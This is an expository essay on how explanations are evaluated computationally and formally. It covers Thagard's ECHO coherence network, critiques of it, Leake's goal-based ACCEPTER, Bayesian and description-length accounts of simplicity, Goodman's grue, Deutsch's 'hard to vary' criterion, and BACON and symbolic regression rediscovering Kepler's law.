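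ECHO updates all the units at once, over and over, until their activations stop changing. The first step is to calculate the net input to each unit, by multiplying the weight of each of its links by the activation of the unit at the other end and adding up the results. If *a* is the unit's current activation and *θ* is a decay rate, the new activation is

*a*(1 − *θ*) + net × (1 − *a*) if the net input is positive,

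*a*(1 − *θ*) + net × (*a* + 1) otherwise.

The first term makes a unit's activation drift back towards 0 when the unit has no support. The second pushes the activation up or down, and the push weakens as the activation approaches 1 or −1.

In his 1997 paper, Thagard gives default values of 0.04 for positive links, −0.06 for negative links and 0.05 for decay. To find them, he did 1,000 runs for most of his major examples, varying the size of each setting between 0.01 and 0.1. ECHO performed well as long as the positive links were weak relative to the negative ones. Otherwise activation could circulate indefinitely without the network settling. He chose these defaults because networks tended to settle quickly with them. Across 15 applications, the larger networks took no more updates to settle than the smaller ones.

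### A network for the seasons

Suppose that a user enters two observations, that Greece is cold in January and that Australia is warm in January. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains both, while Demeter's grief explains only the first. The two hypotheses compete, so they share a negative link. If the links from the evidence unit also have a weight of 0.04, the activations develop like this:

| Unit | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Settled |
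|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece is cold | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0764 | 0.1097 | 0.52 |
| Australia is warm | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0764 | 0.1096 | 0.55 |
| Tilt | 0 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.0090 | 0.51 |
| Demeter | 0 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0044 | −0.17 |

Only the observations change in the first update, because only they have links to the evidence unit. The third update is the first in which the two hypotheses affect each other. The net input to the tilt hypothesis is

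0.04 × 0.0764 + 0.04 × 0.0764 − 0.06 × 0.0016 = 0.0060

and its new activation is

0.0032 × 0.95 + 0.0060 × (1 − 0.0032) = 0.0090.

The Demeter hypothesis has one supporting observation, the Greek winter, and a stronger rival, the tilt hypothesis. Its net input is therefore 0.04 × 0.0764 − 0.06 × 0.0032 = 0.0029, and its activation becomes 0.0044. Its activation keeps rising for a while, but that of the tilt hypothesis rises faster, and eventually the negative link between them subtracts more from Demeter's net input than the Greek winter adds.

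The same arithmetic shows how ECHO trades simplicity against scope. Suppose a different rival explains both observations but needs two hypotheses. Each of its links then has a weight of 0.02, so in the second update each hypothesis reaches 2 × 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0016. Demeter got the same score for explaining one observation without help. At that stage, needing a second hypothesis lowers the score as much as failing to explain one of the two observations. The balance shifts in later updates because the two hypotheses also support each other. This trade-off follows from Thagard's rule for dividing the weights, not from any fact about astronomy.

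According to Mills and Gutierrez, the 1989 version had five adjustable settings: tolerance, simplicity impact, analogy impact, scepticism and data excitation. Thagard conceded that such settings can look arbitrary, but argued that they are less so if one fixed set works for many different cases. Using a fixed set prevents a programmer from adjusting the settings until a favourite theory wins. Its success is weaker evidence that the settings are right, because many others might produce the same results on the same cases.

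### Oxygen and evolution

One of Thagard's main cases was Antoine Lavoisier's eighteenth-century argument for oxygen and against phlogiston. The input consisted of observations about burning and related reactions, the hypotheses of the two theories, and statements of what explained or contradicted what. For example, Lavoisier's account of weight was entered as a statement that two hypotheses, that burning bodies take up oxygen and that oxygen has weight, help to explain why the bodies get heavier. ECHO ranked the oxygen hypotheses above the phlogiston hypotheses.

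For Charles Darwin's argument, ECHO compared evolution by natural selection with the separate creation of each species, and ranked evolution higher. This case also used the analogy principle, because Darwin had defended natural selection by comparing it with the way breeders select animals.

Thagard also tried ECHO on criminal trials. The jury in the trial of Craig Peyer could not agree, but ECHO rejected the hypothesis that he was innocent more easily than it rejected the same hypothesis about another defendant, Chambers. This is the only example in the article where Mills and Gutierrez found that ECHO's result differed from the actual outcome. The difference does not establish whether the program, the jury or the coding of the evidence was at fault.

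ECHO's results in the two scientific cases agree with history, but neither case was a hard test. A student commenting on Mills and Gutierrez's summary complained that both sets of propositions heavily favoured the conclusion that everyone now accepts. Thagard took his cases from Lavoisier's and Darwin's own arguments, and people who argue for a theory tend to list the facts it explains best. A defender of phlogiston would have added the resemblance among metals, Kuhn's example of a fact that only the phlogiston theory explained. Whether ECHO would still have ranked the oxygen theory higher depends on how many such facts the defender added.

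### Who decides what explains what?

Before ECHO runs, a person writes the propositions, labels some of them as data and states which explain which. This is the main objection to treating ECHO as a judge of explanations. Thagard's article appeared with commentaries from other researchers and his reply, and several commentaries raised versions of the objection. Peter Cheng and Mark Keane argued that Thagard had not specified the psychological processes behind explanation, and that without them, saying a hypothesis "explains" some evidence amounts to saying that the two are connected. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, suspected that ECHO's results came from the pattern of links and had little to do with what the propositions meant.

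ECHO's ranking can depend on how the user divides an explanation into hypotheses. In the seasons network, the revised myth says that Demeter banishes heat to the other hemisphere. If the user enters this as one hypothesis that explains both observations, it ties with the tilt of the Earth's axis, and both settle at 0.34. The user could instead split the same story into two hypotheses, one about her grief and one about the banished heat, which jointly explain both observations and each compete with the tilt. The tilt then settles at 0.61 and each half of the myth at −0.31.

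Deutsch would reject the new myth however anyone punctuated it, because its details are easy to vary. ECHO cannot detect this, because its input does not include what else Demeter might have done with the heat. Thagard relies on people to exclude bad explanations at this stage. He writes that scientists would laugh at a colleague who claimed that general relativity and today's baseball scores together explain the motion of the planets. But ECHO would build the links if a user typed in that claim.

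Thagard conceded part of the objection. Mills and Gutierrez report that his original article already listed the programmer's influence over the input and the lack of an agreed definition of explanation among ECHO's limitations. When the philosopher Peter Achinstein asked for a definition, Thagard replied that he could not offer a theory covering every type of explanation. But he thought ECHO did not need one, since inferring that a hypothesis is acceptable because it explains the evidence best requires no special link between explanation and acceptability.

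Thagard conceded less on other points. Eric Dietrich and Jan Zytkow doubted that a user could separate evidence from hypotheses, but Thagard did not find this difficult. Robert McCauley asked how opponents in a dispute could agree on what counts as an analogy, when almost any two things are alike in some way. Thagard answered that this would be a serious problem only if the basic principles of reasoning changed as much as Kuhn's followers believed, and he thought they had exaggerated the change. He called McDermott's worry peripheral, saying that the model still showed how people could evaluate explanatory hypotheses in complex ways.

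The reply to McDermott is the least satisfying. If the meaning of the propositions matters only while a person is coding them, then that person has already applied the most important standard by deciding whether an account explains anything at all. ECHO only works out what follows from many such decisions at once. That can still be useful, because the overall result may be hard to foresee in a large network, and critics who dislike it can change the entry they disagree with and rerun the program.

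Jerry Hobbs questioned even this contribution. He proposed a "naive method" that subtracts the number of hypotheses a theory uses from the number of observations it explains, and claimed that it would give the same answers as ECHO. It does in the seasons example. The tilt scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the original Demeter story scores 1 − 1 = 0. The revised story ties with the tilt at 1 if it counts as one hypothesis, and scores 0 if it counts as two. Thagard replied that the two methods disagree in many possible cases. For example, Hobbs's method counts every observation and hypothesis equally, whereas in ECHO the support a hypothesis receives depends on how acceptable its neighbours are.

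The philosopher Daniel Schoch argued in *A fuzzy measure for explanatory coherence* (2000) that ECHO's links between pairs of propositions cannot adequately represent an explanation that involves more than two. If H1 and H2 jointly explain E1, ECHO records this as three separate links. If other evidence then counts heavily against H2, the link between H1 and H2 will make H1 somewhat less acceptable, but E1 will continue to support H1, even though H1 alone does not explain it. Schoch's alternative evaluates the explanation as a whole, using fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Coherence increases with the degree to which the explanation and the fact it explains are true together, and decreases with the degree to which the explanation is true and the fact is not.

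Thagard himself showed in 1997 how to translate ECHO's input into a network of probabilities, but warned that the translation requires many conditional probabilities that may not be available.

### Principles outside the network

ECHO can change its score for a hypothesis but not its scoring principles. In *New science for old*, one of the original commentaries, Mangan and Palmer (1989) compared Thagard's principles to the categories of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, which shape all experience and cannot be changed by it. They thought this fitted badly with Thagard's examples, which included scientific revolutions. On Kuhn's account, a scientific revolution changes what scientists count as an explanation. In Aristotle's physics, a stone falls because it moves to its natural place. After Galileo, this no longer counted as an explanation, and physicists wanted mathematical predictions. Mangan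 and Palmer concluded that ECHO resembles ordinary science between revolutions, when researchers share a framework and do not question it.

They sketched a different network, called PAN, in which the principles would be units too. Links that depend on analogy, for instance, would work only while the unit for analogy was active. The network could then learn from feedback which kinds of explanation had proved useful, and strengthen or weaken the corresponding units. They admitted they had not worked out the details. They also wanted the network to learn which principles made it more coherent, but it could become more coherent by weakening whichever principle caused the most conflict, even if that principle was a good guide to truth.

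Thagard replied that Mangan and Palmer had overstated how much the principles of explanation change. They had presented Darwin's use of analogy as a new way of supporting a theory, but Thagard pointed out that William Paley, Christiaan Huygens and Augustin Fresnel had all argued from analogy before Darwin. His reply answers their example, but it does not explain how a program could discover that one of its principles was mistaken. When Thagard decided that "contradiction" covered too much, he had to add the principle of competition himself.

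### Explanations for a purpose

ECHO gives every user the same ranking for the same input. But the computer scientist David Leake argued in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation* (1991) that the better explanation depends on what the person asking wants to do with it. Suppose a company goes bankrupt because of bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough, so both explanations are valid. A local politician who wants to prevent more bankruptcies can lower taxes but can't control how companies choose managers, so the tax explanation is more useful to the politician. A shareholder in another company, based in a state with low taxes, learns little from the tax explanation but can look out for bad managers.

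Leake notes that any bankruptcy depends on countless factors, including rival products, consumer demand and the bankruptcy laws, so a usable explanation has to pick out a few. He counts Thagard's theory among those that judge explanations without considering what the explanations are for.

Leake's program ACCEPTER reads simple news stories in a coded form and looks for events that conflict with its stored beliefs and expectations. When it finds one, it offers possible explanations from a library of patterns, such as a dead battery that can keep a car from starting. The user chooses an explanation and enters a purpose. ACCEPTER then checks whether the explanation contains the kind of cause that purpose requires, using nine properties, including how unusual a cause is, whether it is still in effect, and whether someone could repair or block it. To fix a broken device, for example, the user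 needs a cause that is still in effect, repairable and unusual for that device.

One of its roughly 20 stories was the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The design of the booster rockets, the launch procedures, the heat of the flames and the cold weather all contributed. But most of these had been present on earlier successful launches, so they could not explain why this one failed. The cold set this launch apart, so an explanation would have to mention it to help anyone predict the next failure.

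An explanation can serve a purpose without being true. Leake describes a film scene in which a used car breaks down during a test drive. The salesman tells the buyer that he must have put in expensive petrol by mistake, and that the car hates it. This explanation suits him because it hides the fault and suggests that the car is cheap to run. ACCEPTER therefore also checks plausibility. When given the idea that Russia had sabotaged Challenger, it judged it implausible on the grounds that Russia would not risk such a confrontation with the United States, but it rated Libya a more reasonable suspect. Both judgements depended on beliefs about the two countries that people had put into the program.

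ACCEPTER applies different standards for different purposes, but it does not choose the purposes. In the stand-alone version, the user chooses them, and Leake had already decided which properties mattered for each purpose.

Paul O'Rorke argued in his commentary on Thagard's 1989 article that a person's goals and priorities matter when they evaluate explanations. Thagard answered that goals affect which hypotheses people think of but should not affect which ones they accept. McMullin, in his reply to Rudner, similarly distinguished believing that a drug is safe from deciding to use it. Thagard acknowledged that people often believe what suits them, and he planned a program called MOTIV-ECHO to model this. He later helped to design a separate program, modelled on ECHO, for decisions about what to do. *Deliberative coherence* (Millgram and Thagard, 1996) describes it as a way of choosing the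 most coherent plan.

Thagard's answer works for the question of whether high taxes contributed to the bankruptcy, because the shareholder's wishes have no bearing on that. But once both causes are accepted, the politician and the shareholder still have to choose between two true explanations, and ECHO's scores were not meant to help them do that. The later principle of competition may even make this harder. Bad management and high taxes explain the same event and have no explanatory connection to each other, so by default ECHO would link them negatively and each would lower the other's score. Thagard allowed for exceptions when an event has several causes, as when a patient has two diseases, but the user has to know that the bankruptcy is such a case before entering it.

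## Probability and simplicity as a score for explanations

Thagard set ECHO's weights by trying many values and keeping a set that worked. Probability theory could make that search unnecessary. In *From Probability to Consilience*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) argue that the usual standards for explanations are parts of a single calculation, Bayes' rule, which also determines how to combine them.

### Bayes' rule

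Bayes' rule says how far evidence should change someone's belief in an explanation. The probability of the explanation after the evidence is its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the explanation made the evidence, and divided by how probable the evidence was overall:

P(*E* | *x*) = P(*x* | *E*) × P(*E*) / P(*x*)

Here *E* is the explanation and *x* is the evidence. P(*E*) is the *prior* probability, P(*x* | *E*) is the *likelihood*, and P(*E* | *x*) is the *posterior* probability. Anyone comparing two explanations of the same evidence can ignore P(*x*), because it is the same for both. The result only measures relative strength. Accepting an explanation requires a further rule, such as choosing the one with the highest posterior.

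Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the rule starts to look like a sum of scores on different standards. These scores share a scale, which is how Bayesian methods escape Arrow's theorem. For evidence consisting of two facts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, Wojtowicz and DeDeo split the likelihood in two:

log P(*x* | *E*) = [log P(*x*₁ | *E*) + log P(*x*₂ | *E*)] + log [P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | *E*) / (P(*x*₁ | *E*) × P(*x*₂ | *E*))]

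The first bracket is *descriptiveness*, or how well the explanation predicts each fact alone. The remaining term is *co-explanation*, or how much better it predicts the facts together than it would if they were unrelated. The logarithm of the prior adds whatever counts for or against the explanation before any evidence arrives, including its simplicity.

### Two coins that always match

Suppose someone tosses two coins together ten times and they always match, sometimes both heads and sometimes both tails. This could be luck, or a hidden mechanism could make the second coin land the same way as the first. Under both explanations, each coin has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, so the explanations have the same descriptiveness. But the probability of two heads on one toss is 0.25 under luck and 0.5 under the mechanism. The mechanism's co-explanation is therefore log (0.5 / 0.25), or log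 2, per toss, while luck's is log 1, or zero.

Over ten tosses, the mechanism's advantage grows to a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If these are the only two explanations, someone who first gave the mechanism a probability of 1 in 10,000 should now give it about 9 per cent. Ten more matches would raise that to about 99 per cent.

An explanation can predict facts well without tying them together. Suppose the first three tosses had all produced two heads, and someone suggested that both coins were double-headed. This explanation predicts the tosses with certainty, so it has a higher likelihood than the mechanism, but its co-explanation is zero. If a coin can only land heads, seeing it land heads gives no information about the other coin. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that co-explanation requires facts that could have varied.

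The division between descriptiveness and co-explanation also depends on how people describe the facts. Someone could record how the first coin landed and whether the second one matched it. The mechanism gives heads a probability of 0.5 and a match a probability of 1, and the two facts are independent. Its advantage over luck moves from co-explanation to descriptiveness, but the total stays the same. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give a medical version, in which doctors record the difference between temperature and blood oxygen instead of recording each separately. Bayes' rule would rank the explanations in the same order under either description, but a program that reported how well each one "ties the facts together" would give different answers for each description.

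### What the priors decide

A doctor has a patient with two symptoms. One disease, with a prior probability of 0.001, would produce each symptom with a probability of 0.9. Alternatively, the patient might have two separate diseases, each with a prior of 0.02 and each producing one of the symptoms with a probability of 0.95. If the diseases strike independently and each symptom appears independently of the other, the scores are:

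One disease: 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.00081

Two diseases: 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00036

The single disease is more than twice as probable as the two diseases together, even though the two predict the symptoms slightly better and each is twenty times as common. If the two diseases were more common still, with priors of 0.05, their score would rise to about 0.00226, nearly three times that of the single disease. They become the more probable explanation when their priors pass about 0.03, although the symptoms and the fit of each explanation stay the same.

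The single disease came out ahead in the first verdict because the rival explanation needed two unlikely events, and this advantage shrank as those events became more likely. The verdict looks like a preference for simplicity, although the single disease got no separate bonus for being simple.

The single disease also doesn't win by tying the symptoms together. Neither explanation has any co-explanation here, because once the doctor assumes that the patient has the disease, learning of one symptom doesn't change the probability of the other. Only explanations about people in general tie the symptoms together. In *Simon DeDeo on How Explanations Work and Why They Sometimes Fail*, an interview by the physicist Sean Carroll, DeDeo describes a student who takes both French and neuroscience, which makes sense if the student is majoring in linguistics. Suppose that 5 per cent of students major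 in linguistics and take both courses, while everyone else has an independent 10 per cent chance of taking each. Then 14.5 per cent of students take French and 14.5 per cent take neuroscience. If the choices were unrelated, about 2.1 per cent would take both, but 5.95 per cent do. The existence of linguistics majors co-explains the two choices, whereas "this student is a linguistics major" predicts each of them separately.

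Bayes' rule combines judgements, but someone has to supply them. A hospital can estimate the priors of diseases by counting patients, but an astronomer in 1600 had no such records for the hypothesis that the Earth moves. DeDeo told Carroll that many priors come from experience that experts find hard to put into words, such as a mechanic's knowledge of which part usually fails in a particular car. Training also affects priors. When DeDeo presented a cosmological theory as a graduate student, a famous physicist asked how many parameters it had and left when told there were about three. Years later, DeDeo was annoyed by the complexity of a simulation of early settlements in the American Southwest, but an eminent anthropologist asked why it left out wild turkeys.

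Other parts of the prior concern the explanation itself. Wojtowicz and DeDeo define *power* as the descriptiveness expected of an explanation if it were true, and *unification* as its expected co-explanation. People do not always treat these as merits. In one experiment, the researchers asked why a woman called Lois painted her nails in the shower. She might be afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug, or she might be obsessive-compulsive. The second explanation has more unification because it connects her behaviour with many other things she might do, but participants tended to prefer the first.

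Bayes' rule gives every term equal weight, so Wojtowicz and DeDeo regard unequal weights as a source of error. They suggest that conspiracy theorists overvalue co-explanation and undervalue simplicity. For example, a conspiracy that both delayed someone's bus and broke their watch connects the two events, but it requires an elaborate hidden cause.

This may not fully answer Kuhn, who thought that no rule settles how much each standard should count, because scientists can still give simplicity different weights in their priors. If one scientist makes a theory ten times less probable for each extra assumption, a colleague who wants simplicity to count twice as much can make it a hundred times less probable, and both are following Bayes' rule. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that the right amount of simplicity varies by subject.

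### Description length and Solomonoff's prior

One way to set the priors is to derive them from simplicity. Occam's razor is the traditional advice not to assume more than necessary, and *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) mentions two well-known attempts to make it precise.

The *minimum description length* principle treats an explanation as part of a message. The message first states the explanation and then uses it to state the data as briefly as possible. The best explanation is the one that gives the shortest message overall:

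total length = L(*E*) + L(*x* | *E*)

Suppose that the data are the results of 1,000 coin tosses, 900 of them heads. If we assume the coin is fair, each result takes one bit to record, so the message is 1,000 bits long. An efficient code for a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time gives frequent results short descriptions, and needs about 469 bits for the sequence. Stating the number of heads takes another 10 bits, so the biased-coin explanation gives a shorter message, of about 479 bits. If only 510 tosses were heads, the biased-coin code would save less than one bit, but stating the number of heads would still take 10, so the fair-coin explanation would give the shorter message.

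This is Bayes' rule in another form. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a result with probability *p*, so the explanation that gives the shortest message also has the highest posterior probability if each explanation *E* has a prior proportional to 2 to the power −L(*E*).

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff had earlier proposed a more general scheme, which considers every possible computer program. *Solomonoff induction* gives a program ℓ bits long a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. It discards programs that contradict the data and combines the rest to predict what comes next.

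The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. No general method can calculate this length. A computer could try every program in order of length, but some would run forever, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. A programmer who finds a 500-bit program that prints the data knows that the shortest has at most 500 bits, but may never discover whether a shorter one exists.

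It is also unclear why shorter programs should be more likely to be true. Readers debated this in the comments on Richard Ngo's *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation*, which discusses Solomonoff induction. One pointed out that there are infinitely many programs, so their probabilities can add up to 1 only if long programs generally get less than short ones. Another replied that this makes the prior workable but does not connect length with truth. The second reader has the stronger argument, because the need for probabilities to add up to 1 is not evidence about the world.

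According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), scientists can appeal to the razor's past successes, much as McMullin did for other standards, but it remains hard to justify without circular reasoning. The philosopher Richard Swinburne simply treated the razor as a basic principle. The online notebook *Occam's Razor* (2016) agrees that people prefer simpler theories but questions whether there is any good reason to.

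### Why the language matters

The length of an explanation depends on the language used to express it. DeDeo told Carroll that changing the programming language makes little difference to Kolmogorov complexity, perhaps only adding a constant. A program written in one language can run in another if it comes with a translator, so the shortest lengths differ by no more than the length of the translator. With enough data, this difference becomes unimportant. But if the translator is 200 bits long and two explanations differ by only 20 bits, changing the language can change which one is shorter.

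An example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how serious such a reversal can be. He invented the word "grue" to ask, more broadly, why people treat some hypotheses as a sound basis for prediction but not others that the same evidence supports equally well. Something is *grue* if people first observe it before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2050, and it is green, or if they do not observe it before then and it is blue. *Bleen* is the reverse, blue for things first observed before 2050 and green for the rest.

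Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The hypotheses differ on emeralds first seen after 2049, which would be green under the first and blue under the second.

The green hypothesis is shorter in English. Without Goodman's new words, English speakers would have to state the grue hypothesis as "all emeralds are green if first observed before 2050 and blue otherwise". But suppose a language has basic words for grue and bleen and none for green and blue. Its speakers can say "all emeralds are grue", but they would have to state the green hypothesis as "all emeralds are grue if first observed before 2050 and bleen otherwise".

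If the extra clause takes 20 bits, the English speaker starts out giving the green hypothesis about a million times the probability of the grue one. Someone using the other language has the opposite preference. Both can apply Bayes' rule correctly and examine emeralds every day until the end of 2049 without getting any closer to agreement, because the two hypotheses give all those observations the same probability.

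### Are accuracy and conciseness enough?

Luigi Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, claims to have solved this problem and to have shown that accuracy and conciseness are the only standards scientists need. He begins with a more general trick than Goodman's. Anyone can invent a symbol, Ξ, that stands for all the assumptions of any theory, however complicated, and define it so that the theory becomes a single, very short law, "Ξ = 0".

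His solution is to restrict which quantities in a theory count as directly measurable. A direct measurement gives a central value with an unbroken range of error around it. For example, a thermometer might show 20 ± 1 degrees, but a single reading cannot be "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1".

Suppose someone discovers an emerald around midnight as 2050 begins, with a clock that may be a few seconds off. In ordinary terms, the result is one unbroken range, a green stone first seen within a few seconds of midnight. In Goodman's terms, the range splits in two, because the stone is grue if it was found just before midnight and bleen if it was found just after. A supposed grue detector could report a single range only if that range included combinations of colour and time that the ordinary instruments rule out, or if it were more precise than the detector can measure. To match the green theory's accuracy,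 the grue theory would need an additional measurable quantity, which would make it longer.

Scorzato defines a theory's *epistemic complexity* as the length of its assumptions when stated as briefly as possible. They may be stated in any language that preserves the theory's logical content and the precision of its measurements. He rejects a theory if a rival is at least as accurate and as concise, and better in one of these respects. He treats scope as accuracy about more phenomena. Unification either increases scope or reduces the number of assumptions, and fruitfulness counts only after it has produced some other advantage.

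The approach works well against theories whose defenders explain away contrary evidence. Scorzato's example is a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. According to the theory, anyone who claims to have lived there is lying or deceived, so no witness can refute it. A believer could shorten the theory by redefining "people" to exclude supposed residents of Bielefeld. But to use the new definition accurately elsewhere, researchers would have to ask the participants in every survey, whatever its subject, whether they had lived in Bielefeld.

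The rule helps much less with the choices that interested Kuhn. If theory A scores 9 for accuracy and 3 for simplicity, and theory B scores 5 and 8, neither is better in both respects, so Scorzato's rule keeps both. It also keeps both a bare summary of Greek and Australian weather and the explanation based on the Earth's tilt, because the summary is shorter and the tilt explanation covers more. Scorzato thinks choosing among the surviving theories poses no deep problem, since the choice depends on what people need them for, but this leaves out much of what Kuhn wanted to explain.

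Scorzato suggests a way to compare theories that succeed in different experiments. For each failure, scientists can add an assumption to the theory, such as "this experiment is unreliable", until both theories fit the evidence equally well, and then compare the theories' lengths. This turns differences in accuracy into differences in length, because each failed prediction requires an assumption that makes the theory longer. He says that scientists should discard a theory that needs too many or too complex corrections, but he does not say how many are too many.

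A programmer would also have to supply a list of directly measurable quantities. People have instruments for measuring colour and time, but no equally precise grue detector. That is a good reason to prefer "green", but it comes from knowledge of instruments rather than sentence length. A program cannot check every equivalent way of stating a theory either. Scorzato says that scientists estimate complexity from the usual wording, which is reasonable in practice but makes the result depend on language again.

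Scorzato tests his proposal by checking whether it matches choices that scientists broadly agree on, and says he knows of no counterexample. The supporting cases he lists are in his own publications, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. Even a perfect match would show only which standards scientists use. He deliberately does not claim that concise theories are more likely to be true.

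### Is "hard to vary" the same as simple?

Deutsch denies that his standard is simplicity under another name. Elton quotes his reply that an explanation, such as "Demeter did it", can be simple and still very easy to vary.

Ngo is unconvinced. He follows Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, in arguing that "the gods did it" is short only because it predicts nothing in particular. A version that predicted the observations would have to include them all, so it would be very complex. Ngo concludes that simple explanations are hard to vary because they have no room for arbitrary details, so Deutsch does not need a separate standard. The formula that Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed for "hard to vary" also supports this view, since it subtracts complexity from a measure of accuracy.

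Elton's distinction between two kinds of variability helps to settle the dispute. *External variability* is how much someone must change an explanation to fit new data. *Internal variability* is how much they can change it without affecting its predictions.

Ngo's argument works for external variability. At midday in Greece, the Sun is 47 degrees higher at midsummer than at midwinter, which is twice the Earth's tilt of 23.5 degrees. A storyteller could say that a grieving god pushes the Sun down by 47 degrees. So far, each explanation contains one adjustable number. But the tilt also determines how far from the equator the Sun can pass directly overhead and where the midnight sun begins, and it implies that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere. The storyteller has to add another decision by the god for each of these facts, which makes the myth longer, so it scores worse on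 simplicity.

Bayes' rule does not, however, make a general idea less probable just because it has internal variability, meaning that its details are interchangeable. Suppose that the storyteller can choose from 12 gods and 5 motives, and that all 60 combinations make the same predictions about the Sun. Specifying one combination takes about 6 bits, so if the combinations are equally likely, each has a sixtieth of the prior probability of "some god did it". But the probability that some god did it is the sum of all 60, so the penalty disappears. Deutsch regards interchangeable details as a serious fault, so on this point his standard differs from simplicity.

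Elton suggests measuring internal variability by the size of the *Rashomon set*, which contains all the models of a given kind that fit the data about equally well. The set for the myth contains all 60 versions, while the set for the tilt explanation contains only tilts close to 23.5 degrees. But someone first has to decide which gods, motives and angles to consider. Elton notes that if every change is allowed, any explanation can be turned into any other, so all are equally easy to vary.

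In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory* (2015), Deutsch argues that an experiment can refute a theory even when the result is consistent with its predictions. If a theory's only claim is that everything possible happens, it is consistent with any run of matching coins. But it becomes a bad explanation if a rival explains why the coins keep matching. Bayes' rule also favours the rival if the vague theory spreads its probability over all possible results. If the vague theory assigns no probabilities, there is no likelihood to put into the formula.

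### Intelligibility and new standards

Ngo defends simplicity but agrees with Deutsch that prediction is not enough. Solomonoff induction compares programs that produce predictions, and a highly rated program might just simulate the world. Someone who had that program could predict the result of every experiment and still find the program as hard to understand as the world.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge the same limit. If a system predicts well but its workings are hidden, nobody can judge how few assumptions it makes or how it connects the facts. Even if someone uncovers those workings, they may be so unlike anything people value in an explanation that they scarcely count as one. An explanation has to be intelligible before anyone can score it, and their formula has no term for intelligibility. They leave open what makes an explanation intelligible "to us".

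Wojtowicz and DeDeo also doubt that their list of standards is final. They suggest that much of the history of explanation may consist of changes in how much people emphasise a few basic values. But people develop explanations together, so new values may also appear, especially ones that apply before there is any evidence. Adopting such a value would mean changing the prior, which Bayes' rule cannot justify because it starts from the prior.

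## Machines that search for scientific laws

ECHO and Bayes' rule rank explanations that somebody has already thought of. Other programs generate their own candidates, usually formulas or designs, and keep those that score best on an objective. The results depend heavily on which objective the designers chose.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

In 1619 Kepler published the law that *D*³/*P*² has the same value for every planet, where *D* is the planet's average distance from the Sun and *P* is the time it takes to complete an orbit. Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Zytkow and Herbert Simon developed a series of programs called BACON, described in a 1987 book, that could rediscover this and other laws from tables of measurements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes BACON as a search guided by rules of thumb, such as looking for ratios, products and differences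 that stay constant.

Three rules are enough for Kepler's law:

- If a quantity has the same value in every case, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as another falls, calculate their product.

The table gives distances as multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and periods in years.

| Quantity | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
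|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.387 | 1 | 5.203 |
| *P* | 0.241 | 1 | 11.862 |
| *D*/*P* | 1.606 | 1 | 0.439 |
| *D*²/*P* | 0.621 | 1 | 2.282 |
| *D*³/*P*² | 0.998 | 1 | 1.001 |

*D* and *P* rise together, so the program calculates *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies it by *D* and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies these two and gets *D*³/*P*². It stops there because the result is almost constant.

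A person has to decide what counts as "almost" constant. The last row varies by about 0.3 per cent, so a program that required exact equality would keep combining quantities. People also chose the two variables, which was a large part of the work. An astronomer who followed Ptolemy would have had little reason to list each planet's distance from the Sun. If the table had also included brightness, colour and distance from the Earth, the program would have had many more combinations to try, and with only three planets some might have come out constant by chance. King thinks BACON mattered less for rediscovering laws than for showing that a machine could do part of scientific discovery in explicit steps.

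Kepler's law also gives no cause. Isaac Newton later supplied one, by proposing that the Sun's gravity bends each planet's path. For a circular orbit, the acceleration due to gravity must equal the acceleration needed to keep the planet on the circle:

*GM*/*D*² = 4π²*D*/*P*²

Here *M* is the Sun's mass and *G* is a constant of nature. Rearranging gives *D*³/*P*² = *GM*/4π². The planets share one value of this ratio because they all orbit the Sun, and Jupiter's moons should share a different one because they orbit Jupiter. BACON would not look for this explanation, because none of its rules applies once a quantity is constant.

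### Trading error against length

King notes that researchers would now call BACON's task *symbolic regression*. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of an equation, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the numbers that best fit the data. In symbolic regression, the computer also searches for the form. It combines variables, numbers and operations into many formulas and modifies the most successful ones.

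To prevent overfitting, the objective usually penalises length as well as error:

score = error + λ × length

The lowest score wins, and λ is the price of each extra symbol. Suppose that a program has three candidates for calculating *P* from *D*, using the same three planets:

| Formula for *P* | Symbols | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|
| *D* | 1 | 2.268 |
| *D* × √*D* | 4 | 0.002 |
| *a* + *b* × *D* + *c* × *D* × *D* | 11 | 0 |

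The second formula is Kepler's law rearranged. It wins if λ is between about 0.0003 and 0.76. With a smaller λ, the third formula wins, because a curve with three adjustable numbers can pass exactly through three points. But that curve predicts an orbital period of roughly 278 years for Neptune, which is about 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. The true period is about 165 years, as Kepler's law predicts. If λ is above 0.76, the first formula wins, even though it gets Jupiter's period wrong by more than six years.

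The user normally sets λ, or a limit on length that serves the same purpose. Some programs instead print the best formula of each length and let the user pick one. The user also lists the permitted operations, and leaving out square roots would remove Kepler's law from this search. Minimum description length could replace λ, but the formula it selected would depend on the language used to write the formulas.

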